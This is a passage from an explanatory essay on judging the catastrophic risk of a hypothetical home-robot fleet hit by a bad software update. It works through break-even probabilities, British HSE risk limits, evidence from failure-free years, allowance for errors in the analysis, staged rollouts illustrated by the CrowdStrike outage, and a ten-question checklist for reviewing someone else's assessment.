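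The case for refusing the robots is much stronger near the top of the disputed range than near the bottom. At 1%, the fleet kills more people than it saves on average, and many of the dead would be people who never chose to own a robot. At 0.05%, a ban would lead to 52 more expected deaths a year. Someone could still defend that ban by arguing that 10,000 deaths in one catastrophe are much worse than 10,000 separate deaths, but the catastrophe would have to be about 31 times as bad to outweigh the benefits.

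### Why individual risk misses the problem

At the break-even probability, 160 expected deaths a year among two million people give each person an average risk of 1 in 12,500 a year. This is below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The fleet would exceed that limit only if the yearly chance of a bad update were above about 2%, and it would fail the break-even test at a lower probability than that.

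The same individual risk could come from separate deaths every year or mostly from a rare night with 10,000 deaths, as with the steady machine and the disaster machine. HSE notes that society may reject the total risk even when the average risk to each person is low, as the reaction to a railway disaster may show.

Some people can also face a higher risk than the average. If nearly all the deaths were among 200,000 frail people who could not get out of the way, their risk at break-even would be about 1 in 1,250, far above the limit.

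### What ten clean years would show

Suppose the fleet runs for ten years without a bad update. That is 30 billion robot-hours, enough to estimate the ordinary death rate quite well. If single-robot faults killed 30 people in that time, the 95% interval would be about two to four deaths a year.

For the bad update, however, the fleet has completed only ten trials, one for each year. Setting (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 26% a year, which is more than 16 times the break-even probability of 1.57% and about 1,300 times the British limit. Even if the true chance were 1.57% a year, the fleet would have an 85% chance of going ten years without a disaster. Lowering the bound to 1.57% would take about 190 years without a disaster.

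The bound also assumes that all ten years are equally relevant to the software now in use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) develops a cautious way to give older evidence partial weight. In its example, a driverless car goes from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter trials then count for about as much as 120 failure-free summer ones. The car's software stays the same, so this ratio does not apply directly to software updates. But if ten years with older software counted as only five with the current version, the upper bound for the robots would rise to 45%.

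A fault can also go unnoticed through several harmless updates, as happened before the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of its security software supplied 20 pieces of data where another expected 21. Tests missed the mismatch, and the first few updates caused no trouble because none needed the missing item. The July 19 update needed it, and Windows computers that received the update crashed.

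### What if the estimate is wrong?

The company would probably rely on an analysis of its design and tests instead. If its engineers put the yearly chance of a bad update at one in a million, that estimate would easily pass the break-even test and just meet the stricter British line for 10,000 deaths.

But the analysis might be wrong. Say there is a 1% chance of a serious mistake, and that the yearly chance of disaster would then be 5%. The overall chance is

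0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05% a year. That is 500 times the engineers' figure. It exceeds the 0.02% limit but is still only about 1/31 of the break-even probability.

A 1% chance of a mistake isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite studies of hospital drug charts that suggest a dosing error rate of about 1–2%, even though patients' lives are at stake. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Most of these errors came from rounding and copying, so they might not have changed the papers' conclusions.

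Safety researchers have applied the same reasoning to aircraft. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where safety assessments were badly wrong. Strigini (2025) supposed that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger who knows only that the model is new then faces about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident on that flight.

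The 5% for the robots is much harder to defend. Other guesses give these overall chances:

| Chance that the analysis is wrong | Overall chance if the yearly risk is then 0.5% | Overall chance if it is then 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0006% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

All six results are below the break-even probability, so we can be fairly confident that the robots' benefits outweigh their expected harm. Only three results meet the 0.02% limit, and whether the company meets it depends on two numbers that nobody can measure.

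Clean years are more useful combined with the analysis than alone. If the analysis is wrong and the yearly risk is 5%, the fleet has only a 60% chance of ten clean years, whereas they are almost certain if the analysis is right. A clean decade therefore lowers the chance that the analysis is wrong from 1% to about 0.6%, and the overall risk from 0.05% to 0.03% a year. Reaching 0.02% would take about 18 clean years, assuming each update to the robots is as safe as the ones before it.

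### Testing a safeguard

Besides keeping the robots as they are or withdrawing them, the company could send each update to 1% of the robots at a time and stop if anything goes wrong. A bad update would then reach 10,000 robots before the company stopped it, and kill about 100 people instead of 10,000.

At a yearly chance of 0.05%, the slower updates save about five expected lives a year (0.0005 × 9,900), worth some $50 million. If they cost $20 million a year, they are clearly worth it.

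The calculation assumes that every dangerous fault shows up in the first group, but a date-dependent fault might not. The safeguard would still pay for itself if it caught about 40% of dangerous faults. The CrowdStrike fault would have been easy to catch because it crashed computers soon after they received the update. The update was live for only 78 minutes but crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for this kind of update, with a waiting period between stages.

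Whether the safeguard looks worthwhile depends on whether the company allows for mistakes in its analysis. If the company takes its own estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at face value, the safeguard would save only about 0.01 lives a year, worth $99,000, at a cost of $20 million. The cost would be about 200 times the benefit, which is grossly disproportionate by any British standard. With the 0.05% figure, which allows for mistakes, the cost is only 0.4 times the benefit.

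British inspectors would probably not accept the company's objection in any case. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says that employers can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to argue against good practice unless their alternative is clearly at least as effective. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes staged releases as standard practice in software engineering. Netflix tests its software this way, and *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that the method has caught bugs before they reached all users. These precedents are weaker than they seem, because a slow website is easier to notice and less harmful than a robot that occasionally strikes someone.

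The safeguard cuts the death toll from 10,000 to 100, but the 50-death criterion still applies to an accident of that size. The yearly chance of the accident is still 0.05%, so the fleet exceeds the limit. Under a criterion with a single threshold, the company gets no credit for this 99% reduction, but would get full credit for reducing the toll from 100 to 49, which would save far fewer lives.

A smaller first group would solve this problem. If the company first updated 1,000 robots, a bad update would kill about ten people, and the chance that it killed nobody and so went unnoticed would be tiny. If this caught at least 60% of dangerous faults, the yearly chance of an accident with 50 or more deaths would fall to 0.02% or less, which meets the limit. The company could avoid even those ten or so deaths by putting the first 1,000 robots in empty test homes.

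The company could also expand the fleet in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this for new types of system. A small fleet limits the harm from a failure, and its record of safe operation gives some support for expanding it.

Staged updates also make it easier to compensate victims, because ordinary insurance can cover $1 billion of harm but not $100 billion. Compensation matters most to children, visitors and others who did not choose the robots, since the 60 prevented deaths might all be among owners.

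### A checklist for someone else's assessment

In *Analysis Quality Test Battery* (2019), Lathrop, Roed and colleagues drew up questions for the Society for Risk Analysis based on failings they had seen in practice. In one case, a major model ignored a shortage of a critical resource to save work. This distorted its ranking of threats, and nobody made that clear to its users. An analysis isn't expected to pass every test, but analysts are asked to explain what each shortfall means for the decision. A later version, described in *Defining and assessing risk analysis quality* by Lathrop, Dikmen and colleagues, has 76 questions.

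A shorter list, drawing on those questions and on the robot example, is enough for a first reading:

1. Does the assessment say what fails, how many machines could fail together, and how people would stop them?
2. Does it compare the technology with what people would realistically do otherwise, including a safer version of the same machine?
3. Does it count clean years for faults that could affect the whole fleet, instead of robot-hours?
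4. Do the records cover the current software and say what kind of failure occurred? Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records without this detail can make software look dangerously safe, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.
5. Does the probability allow for mistakes in the analysis, and has anyone independent checked it?
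6. Does the conclusion survive if the main guesses are wrong by a factor of three? For the robots, dividing 0.05% by three would meet the British limit, while multiplying it by three would still pass the break-even test.
7. Does the assessment give the chance of a large accident separately from the average number of deaths and the risk to each person?
8. If it uses a safety limit, what kind of hazard did the regulator write that limit for?
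9. Who bears the risk without sharing the benefits, and could the company pay them after the worst accident?
10. Who paid for the assessment, and what would they lose if it came out against the technology?
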